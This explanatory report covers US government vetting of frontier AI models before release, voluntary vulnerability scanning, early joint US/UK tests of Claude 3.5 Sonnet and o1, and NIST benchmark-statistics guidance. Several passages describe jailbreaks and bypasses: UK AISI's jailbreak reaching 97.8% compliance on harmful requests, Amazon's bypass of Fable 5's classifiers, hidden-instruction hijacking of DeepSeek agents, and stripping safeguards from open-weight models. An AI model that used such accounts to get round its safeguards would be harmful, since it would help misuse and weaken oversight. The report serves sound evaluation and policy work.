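# Government vetting of frontier AI models before release, and voluntary vulnerability scanning

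## What is inspected when a model is vetted and when software is scanned

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, once connected to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some frontier models have also become very good at hacking. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US developer Anthropic ranks its own Mythos 5 model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers and defenders can both use that skill. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes intruders who use AI to carry out several stages of an attack, and defenders who use it to detect flaws in source code.

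Governments have two main ways of responding. Vetting is government testing of a model's national-security risks before release, meant to inform whether, when and to whom the developer releases it. Testers inspect the model itself to learn what it could do in the wrong hands. In cooperative scanning, AI companies, software owners and agencies voluntarily work together, often using AI models, to find, confirm and patch flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power companies run. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 ("the order"), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up both as voluntary programmes.

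People confuse vetting with scanning because the same model can be tested in one and used as the tool in the other. Suppose, for example, that a US company has just trained a model called Heron, and that an unrelated vendor sells software that several hundred hospitals use to keep their patient records.

### Heron under test

At first, only the company's staff use Heron. During development, the company may voluntarily ask the federal government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. If it asks, agencies run Heron through a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it qualifies. The NSA is the intelligence agency within the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name) that intercepts foreign communications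 and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

If Heron passes the threshold, the company may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, the organisations that the developer and the government together choose for early access. The White House text counts the 30 days back from that release, not from publication as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, and the public may have to wait much longer. The text sets no minimum, so two days of access would satisfy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says possible gaps in the scheme include reviews too short to find the risks and developers who decline to take part. It adds that holding sensitive model details and threat data together in federal systems may attract attackers.

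The company may also deal with a second group of testers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, houses an AI testing centre that has had three names. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name matches the government's preferred term for AI, which became "Super Intelligence" under a September order, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. This report uses "the Commerce centre" for the centre under all three names.

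The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it covers more than the order's benchmark. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the lead for unclassified evaluations and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its focus. The division of work with the NSA is less clear than this suggests, because Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes the centre testing those three companies' models in classified environments.

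This work produces test results and the NSA's decision on the designation, but not a permit. The order expressly gives no authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the results are bad, the company decides whether to strengthen Heron's protections, limit access to a few partners, or postpone the release, and nothing in the order stops it from publishing Heron anyway.

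Other laws might give the government binding power over models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two models that it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and the controls ended on 30 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented and notes that a customer has already sued to overturn it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The government used this binding measure after release, in response to a report by researchers at Amazon rather than a result from voluntary vetting.

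### Heron at work on the hospital program

In scanning, by contrast, Heron's developer lets the software vendor use the model, and the vendor gives the model access to its code. The vendor will probably want a version of Heron with some protections lifted, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks is poorly suited to finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs such a scheme, Project Glasswing, for selected defenders and infrastructure providers.

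Heron reads the code and lists suspected flaws. Engineers then have to confirm each one, usually by triggering it in a test copy of the program, because a model can report flaws that do not exist. Checking each false alarm takes an engineer an afternoon. They rank the confirmed flaws by how much damage an attacker could do. The vendor then writes, tests and releases a patch, which each of the several hundred hospitals may or may not install.

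When many companies scan at once, someone has to keep them from searching the same code twice and overwhelming the same few maintainers with reports. The order gives that job to a clearinghouse under the Treasury, the US finance ministry, whose concerns include the security of the banks. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse takes in reported flaws, ranks them, coordinates the checks that confirm them and helps to get patches out. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, it works inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) existing platform for handling vulnerability reports. Paul Hastings, another law firm, describes CISA as the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates cybersecurity policy and the protection of critical infrastructure.

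The scan produces a list of confirmed flaws and, with luck, a patch for each. Only the vendor can change its code, and only the hospitals can install the change. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it can offer private hospitals only tools, services and advice. If the scan finds a grave flaw that the vendor has no staff to repair, the hospitals are arguably worse off than before, because the flaw remains and more people know about it.

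### How one can work while the other fails

If voluntary vetting goes well, the testers find Heron dangerous and the company withholds it. But if nobody has scanned the hospital program, its flaws remain for another model to find. The June episode gives an idea of how likely that is. Amazon researchers had got Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, the last from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested reproduced the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result because its two best models were offline at the time. Still, withholding the strongest model gives very little protection against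 the discovery of such routine flaws.

In the reverse case, the vendor patches everything that Heron found, the hospitals install the patches, and the company releases Heron to the public with weak protections. The hospital program is safer, but Heron's users can now search for vulnerabilities in programs that nobody scanned.

Some of the harm a model could do involves no faulty software, so patching cannot prevent it. When Anthropic launched its two models in June, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The task was to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for it. The company worried that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, and it arranged for Fable 5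 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. The order's own benchmark measures only hacking ability, so the biological side of voluntary vetting depends on the Commerce centre's agreements and whatever tests the developer runs.

### Capability and safeguards

Anthropic's two June models also show why "is this model dangerous?" is an ambiguous question. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model, so they have the same capability, meaning what the model can do without safeguards. They differ in their safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities. Fable 5 was released to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor each exchange and divert risky requests to an older model. Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They also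 kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, in tests where nobody was trying to bypass them. A tester who saw only those scores would conclude that Fable 5 poses no hacking risk. Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, was the strongest hacking model in the world, according to Anthropic.

Testers therefore need two separate measurements. To measure capability, they turn the safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. It did this with the Commerce centre (CAISI) in July 2026, turning off the safeguards of US models to test their capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a new Moonshot model with these US models, whose public versions keep their safeguards on.

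Testers measure safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get past them. A technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reported weaknesses, and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief session. Within three days of launch, the government had learned of Amazon's narrower bypass. A government can use a clean result to judge how much effort has failed so far, but the result does not guarantee that the safeguards will hold.

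Safeguards can also change much faster than the model beneath them. One published jailbreak can weaken them overnight, and a developer can repair them almost as quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests, and the Commerce centre tested the safeguards before and after the change. A vetting decision that relies on safeguards therefore needs to be repeated when they change. The order has no provision for testing safeguards. Anthropic has since promised the government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, but that pledge covers only Anthropic.

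### Stages of release, and the one that nobody can undo

Heron might reach the public in steps: internal use, then government testers, then trusted partners with some safeguards lifted, then everyone with the safeguards on. At every step, the model runs on computers the developer controls or rents, and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can go back a step. Anthropic did this in June when it withdrew a model from users worldwide. It restored the model less than three weeks later.

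Publishing the weights removes that option. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. AISI, the UK institute, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer loses monitoring, classifiers and bans on abusive users, because all three depend on control over access. Training a model to refuse still has an effect after download, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. Copies spread to private machines that nobody can monitor, and the developer cannot recall them.

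For an open-weight model, then, the decision has to be based mainly on the capability result, even if the safeguard result is good. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open models. It added that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

The last useful moment to test a model is just before its weights are published, and in summer 2026 two Chinese companies left time for this, each choosing for itself how long. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 performed well below the best US models at hacking, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported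 that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because of the model's hacking ability. Selected launch partners got access first. An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

How long the hospital vendor has also depends on how fast open models catch up. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The newer figure comes from two open models, and AISI thinks its set-up slightly understated what they can do, which would make the true gap shorter. AISI does not claim to know whether open models will repeat the large jump that the best closed models made in April 2026. If the gap holds for Heron, and voluntary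 vetting leads its developer to restrict it to trusted partners, the vendor has perhaps half a year to find the vulnerabilities Heron can find, write patches and install them in several hundred hospitals before anyone can download a model of similar ability.

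## 2023 to 2025: the first government tests before release

The US government first tried to learn about models like Heron by requiring their developers to report on them. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) instructed the Commerce Secretary to demand regular reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. This applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse these tasks.

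Commerce had to set the exact technical conditions later. Until it did, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows it before training begins, which mattered because the reports had to cover planned training as well as finished models.

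Companies also had to report how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to bring out a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST wrote guidance for such tests, a company had to hand over any results it already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other subjects. The government would see the company's results but not the model. The reporting rules did not expressly require companies to run tests, and they gave no agency the power to block the release of a model that did badly. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when NIST AI 800-1, the agency's guidance on misuse risks, was still a draft.

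By then the Commerce centre, under its first name, had found another way to get access to models. In August 2024 it signed separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The memorandums were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They remained in place after the 2023 order ended.

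### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first detailed public result was a November 2024 report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). US AISI, as the Commerce centre was then known, and UK AISI tested the model separately and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model was released. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with its June 2024 version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not in every test.

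In many tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sent it the task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the program ran it in an isolated virtual environment and added the output to the record for the next round. Before the runs that counted, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks, read the logs and fixed prompts and tools that had hindered the model. This is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

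For hacking, the main measure was Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who can see whether an attack has worked can try again after a failure, so one success may be enough. Unreliable models can still score well on this measure. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

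The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. The US testers used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, and allowed 100 messages per attempt. The new Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, and no model solved any of the 16 that took more than 75 minutes.

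The British testers used 47 challenges. They had kept 32 private, partly so that the solutions were less likely to be in the models' training data. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. At the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little security knowledge, the new Sonnet scored 90%, against 82% for the June version. On the 14 challenges at the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience, it scored 36% (five challenges), against 29% (four) for the June version.

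The British testers then looked at how much human help the model would need on tasks it had failed. In one apprentice-level task, which involved stealing an administrator's login, they gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code, but it still could not write a working attack. This failure is better evidence of a real limit than a zero in an automated test, which may only reflect a badly formatted answer.

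In biology, the US testers used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory research. The model was clearly weaker than human experts at planning molecular cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as good as them at reading tables. Without tools, it did much worse than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It did slightly better than them when the testers gave it a programming environment with biology software, which the experts had also been free to use. The same model could therefore look safe or worrying in this area depending on whether the testers gave it tools.

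None of these questions was about weapons. The US testers wrote that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would be a better guide to its real effect. UK AISI also ran biological tests but withheld the findings, so the public learned little about the risk governments feared most.

In the software and AI development tests, the testers examined whether the model could speed up the development of other AI systems, including harmful ones. The model had five attempts at each of nine tasks from a benchmark called MLAgentBench, in which it had to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning system. Scores were scaled so that the unimproved system was 0% and the best human result was 100%. Sonnet averaged 57%, and its lead over the June version was not statistically significant. On the harder machine-learning tasks in the British set, it succeeded once in 20 attempts.

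The safeguards did badly. UK AISI tested the new version with a jailbreak it had built for the June version and left unchanged. The model complied with 77.8% of requests drawn from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, at the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. Unlike some jailbreaks, this one did not make the model noticeably less competent. The model correctly answered 60.1% of a set of hard science questions with the jailbreak and 60.6% without it. The US testers scored the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers got the lowest score, but under each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or more.

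UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting answers to malicious requests, and added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public systems. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. The memorandum was not binding, so it could not have made Anthropic wait. The model's hacking skills reached only around apprentice level, so weak safeguards probably mattered less than they would in 2026.

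US AISI and UK AISI were open about the limits of their results. They had the model for a limited period, while users would have months to find better techniques. They spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so an attacker with a larger budget might get more out of the model. UK AISI's hacking tests used one agent design and included no tasks at the level of state hackers. Both institutes wrote that nobody should read the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". That disclaimer is awkward for a test before release, but it is correct, because a decision to release depends on the most a model can do and the scores were evidence only of a minimum.

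### An unfinished o1

Testing OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, presented a different problem. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the early version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and reran the full set of tests. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one, and this time the report had no section on safeguards.

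On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. But it scored 79% on the British non-expert tasks, below Sonnet's 90%. The report lists o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary and 36% in its results, so neither figure is very reliable.

One group of UK AISI's tasks tested whether a model could handle tools that sometimes malfunctioned. o1 succeeded 24% of the time, while its predecessor, o1-preview, succeeded 73% of the time. The most likely reason is that the early version of o1 had trouble using tools. If so, the test measured a defect that OpenAI might have fixed by launch, and the low score would have reassured people without good reason. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time it had.

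The biology tests had become more careful, and small changes in method could raise or lower the scores. The US testers rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions so that the model had to supply its own answer. Scores generally fell, which suggests that o1 had been getting some answers right by eliminating wrong options. Many of the new errors were off by only one, such as 380 for a DNA fragment whose correct length was 379. On the cloning questions, o1 with tools matched human experts when the testers took its most frequent answer over 20 attempts.

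### TRAINS and the move into classified work

For o1, cybersecurity experts from CISA and the NSA read transcripts of the models' hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. Both agencies had just joined the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the Commerce centre chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members: the Defense Department's AI office, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's remit included nuclear, chemical and biological risks, hacking, and conventional military uses. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

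The members lend the centre specialists and equipment, develop new tests with it, and carry out joint risk assessments. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) welcomed the taskforce as a chance for its researchers to evaluate models before deployment. *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, a note by the law firm Hunton, traces the TRAINS taskforce to a National Security Memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. The memorandum assigned classified testing for hacking ability to the NSA, and classified testing for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department.

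Some of this work is secret for good reason. To judge whether a model gives correct advice about a nuclear weapon, testers need to know the correct answer, and publishing a set of such questions and answers would be dangerous. But nobody outside government can check the results of a classified test by repeating it, as they can with Cybench, whose 40 challenges anyone can download.

### A new name and a new task

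On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed CAISI. His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported Lutnick's complaint that censorship and regulation had come in "under the guise of national security".

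The practical change was smaller than the language suggested. The centre stayed inside NIST, continued to test models and still relied on voluntary agreements. It was to focus on the "demonstrable risks" of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It also gained two tasks that had more to do with international competition, which were to assess foreign models, including their use for political influence, and to oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to US companies.

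The two companies kept cooperating with the government. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presented the work in September 2025 as protection for the private sector against malicious hackers and other security risks. The same month, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described a collaboration that had grown out of its voluntary agreement and now included red-teaming OpenAI's agents. CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, the work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities. The 2024 tests had examined what harm users might do with a model, whereas a vulnerability in an agent can let an outsider harm the agent's users. Developers have a commercial interest in finding such flaws.

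### DeepSeek, tested without its help

At the end of September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four US models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. The main findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* were:

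| What the centre measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Compliance with overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the US models |
| Hijacking, where hidden instructions divert an agent from its user's task | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey |
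| Cost at similar performance | One US model cost 35% less on average |

Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The president had instructed the centre to study Chinese models, and its boss had a view on how they should compare with American ones, so there is reason to want the methods in full. But the gap in the jailbreak result is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The capability scores are now out of date. In the centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, which NIST published in 2026, the model came close to the best US models in mathematics and natural science but solved only 32% of a set of hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

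The centre downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models itself, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), so it did not need the company's cooperation. With public weights, testers can take as long as they like, modify the model, repeat a test and publish what they find. But they do not see any filters that the developer adds to its hosted service, and they start too late to influence the release.

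Developers can give testers access before release, when a warning can still lead to changes, and can include versions that the public never gets. For the Sonnet tests, Anthropic supplied a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual tendency to refuse. The US testers used it to grade harmful answers that an ordinary model might have refused to grade. But testers depend on the company to invite them, choose the version and decide how much time they get.

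### The powers the centre lacked

No company had to let the centre test its models. Executive Order 14110 had required companies to submit reports but not to give access to their models, and the reporting requirement ended in January 2025. The centre could test what OpenAI and Anthropic offered, but it had announced no such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, which signed only in May 2026. By then, MeriTalk reported, the centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration's priorities.

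The centre also could not delay a release. If Sonnet's hacking scores had been alarming, the centre's staff could only have told Anthropic. The 2024 reports set no threshold, meaning a test result at which a model counts as dangerous enough to trigger some measure, so there was no agreed point at which the staff should have objected.

Finally, nobody was required to publish anything. The two joint reports gave task numbers, error margins and the testers' own mistakes, so outsiders could dispute the findings. But the institutes could withhold any of this, as UK AISI did with its biology findings on both models.

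## January to March 2026: NIST's draft methods for benchmark testing

The Commerce centre published more about its methods in early 2026 but gained no new powers. NIST AI 800-2, dated 30 January, covers how to run benchmarks. NIST AI 800-3, dated 19 February, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST AI 800-4, from March, surveys the problems of monitoring AI systems after release. All three are non-binding, and only AI 800-2 is formally a draft.

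### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark score is usually an average of many individual results. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The evaluator's program puts each question into a prompt and sends it to the model, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answer is. A scoring program finds the chosen option in the reply and compares it with the answer key. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is the average across all the questions.

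Each step can change the score without any change in the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond, in which average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. The difference was not statistically significant because the test has so few questions, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much. In agent tests, the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in several steps, has a far larger effect.

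Suppose the government wants to use a benchmark score to decide whether Heron could break into hospital software. The tasks have to resemble that work, Heron needs a fair chance to do them, and the scoring program has to identify successes correctly. The early version of o1 arguably didn't get a fair chance, because its trouble with tools lowered its scores. The uncertainty in the score also has to be smaller than the gap between the score and the threshold, or the decision will depend partly on chance.

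### The three stages of AI 800-2

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2 as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. The guidance draws on the centre's work with US developers and covers only automated benchmarks, which a program can run and score. NIST sorted the practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

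In the first stage, evaluators write down what they want to learn before looking for a benchmark. Their purpose determines which score matters. A buyer may care about a model's usual performance, whereas NIST notes in the draft that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by nine countries and the European Union that builds on AI 800-2, advises evaluators to read the questions themselves where they can, and to check whether these measure the ability in question or only something related to it. Evaluators should avoid saturated benchmarks, on which all the leading models score too high to be told apart. They should also consider contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions or their format in training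 and so scores higher than it would on new ones. Keeping questions private, as UK AISI did with most of its hacking challenges, reduces that risk.

The second stage begins with a protocol, the full set of procedures for prompting the model, running it and scoring its output. NIST gives four principles for designing one: comparability between models, external validity (test conditions that resemble real use), cost control, and performance optimisation (the draft's term for elicitation). These can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt standardises the comparison, but a model that the prompt suits badly will seem weaker than it is. The International Network recommends that testers always grade every model's output in the same way, but decide how far to standardise prompts and settings according to what they want to learn. For vetting, this is a reason to adapt the set-up to each model,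 since a user who wants to do harm will do the same.

Evaluators then write the code, run it, track the results and look for bugs. They should log each change to the protocol and its effect on the score, because a tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with a set-up that works only on those questions. The guide also warns against trusting automatic graders, which are often language models, until someone has compared a sample of their marks with human judgements.

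In the third stage, evaluators estimate how uncertain the score is and report the score with suitable qualifications. NIST names two sources of variation that can be added together. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. NIST warns that this sum may leave out the effects of the prompt format or the task environment. It suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as averages and, as an emerging practice, releasing transcripts. Both are easier with a public benchmark than with a classified one, where even a transcript of failed attempts can reveal the tasks.

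These methods leave out much of what vetting needs. NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and it expects to write guidance on other kinds of test. The International Network's guide excludes attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most problems specific to agent testing to other documents, although the most worrying hacking results come from agents.

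NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. NIST's list of updates for the Commerce centre showed no final version in early December, and the International Network's July guide still linked to the initial draft. Other governments are already using the draft. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), cites AI 800-2 as a source of best practice on disclosing results.

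### What commenters wanted changed

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the most detailed of the comments discussed here, concerns reliability. It draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs of each task. It argues that agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter in use. If an agent fails on the same identifiable tasks every time, its users can route those tasks elsewhere, but they cannot plan around an agent that fails on different tasks in each run.

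The researchers divided reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with technical faults such as a server timing out, yet failed when someone reworded an instruction. The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft had treated the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

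They also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort some of these measures more than accuracy. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, some agents looked overconfident because they had confidently solved a task but were marked wrong by a faulty key. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, the scores for self-knowledge improved for almost every agent.

In vetting, low reliability is poor reassurance about a dangerous model, because an attacker who can retry may not need the reliability that an airline needs from an agent handling refunds. Repeated runs are still useful for vetting because, unlike a single run, they separate tasks that a model fails every time from tasks that it solves occasionally.

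The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups described a trial of the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The trial used language models that recommended houses to buyers, where the concern was racial steering. The groups asked for explicit tests for discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment, which national-security vetting does not cover. In findings that apply more widely, staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

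The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a shorter submission, points out that people without technical training increasingly rely on evaluation results for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. They are likely to see one percentage and take it at face value, although it can be the answer to two different questions.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all the potential questions similar to those, which the benchmark represents. Evaluators often report one figure without specifying which they mean. The best estimate may well be the same for both, but the uncertainty can differ greatly.

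Suppose testers run Heron ten times on each of the 100 questions in a hacking benchmark. It passes 60 questions every time and fails the other 40 every time, so 600 of the 1,000 runs succeed and its score is 60%. A model that scores below the threshold of 65% counts as safe enough to release.

A hurried analyst might treat the 1,000 runs as independent, like 1,000 tosses of a coin. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.55 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that should capture the true value about 95 times in 100. It extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 57% to 63%. The whole interval lies below 65%, so the analyst clears the model.

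But the runs are not independent. Heron always gets the same result on a given question, so the nine repeat attempts add no information. For generalised accuracy, the testers have only 100 independent results, one for each question. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), about 4.9 points, and the interval is 60% ± 9.6, or roughly 50% to 70%. Heron could plausibly score above the threshold on a fresh set of similar questions, so the testers cannot clear Heron on this result.

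Heron's benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%. If anyone repeated the test with the same questions, Heron would get the same 60 right, so the score has no sampling error.

*Beyond the Singular*, a 2025 paper on repeated runs, gives a useful way to separate the two kinds of variation. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats a benchmark as a two-level process, in which the questions come from a wider distribution of difficulty and the model then produces several answers to each. With n questions and k runs of each, the squared standard errors are:

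- for generalised accuracy, (B + W/k) / n
- for benchmark accuracy, (W/k) / n

B is the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. W is the average variance within a question, which reflects how inconsistent the model is when it meets the same question again. For Heron, B is 0.24 and W is zero. For a model with a 60% chance of success on every question, B would be zero and W would be 0.24. Both score about 60%, but their intervals differ:

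| Method or measure | Heron: always passes 60 questions, always fails 40 | A model with a 60% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 runs treated as independent | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | exact | ±3.0 points |
| Generalised accuracy | ±9.6 points | ±3.0 points |

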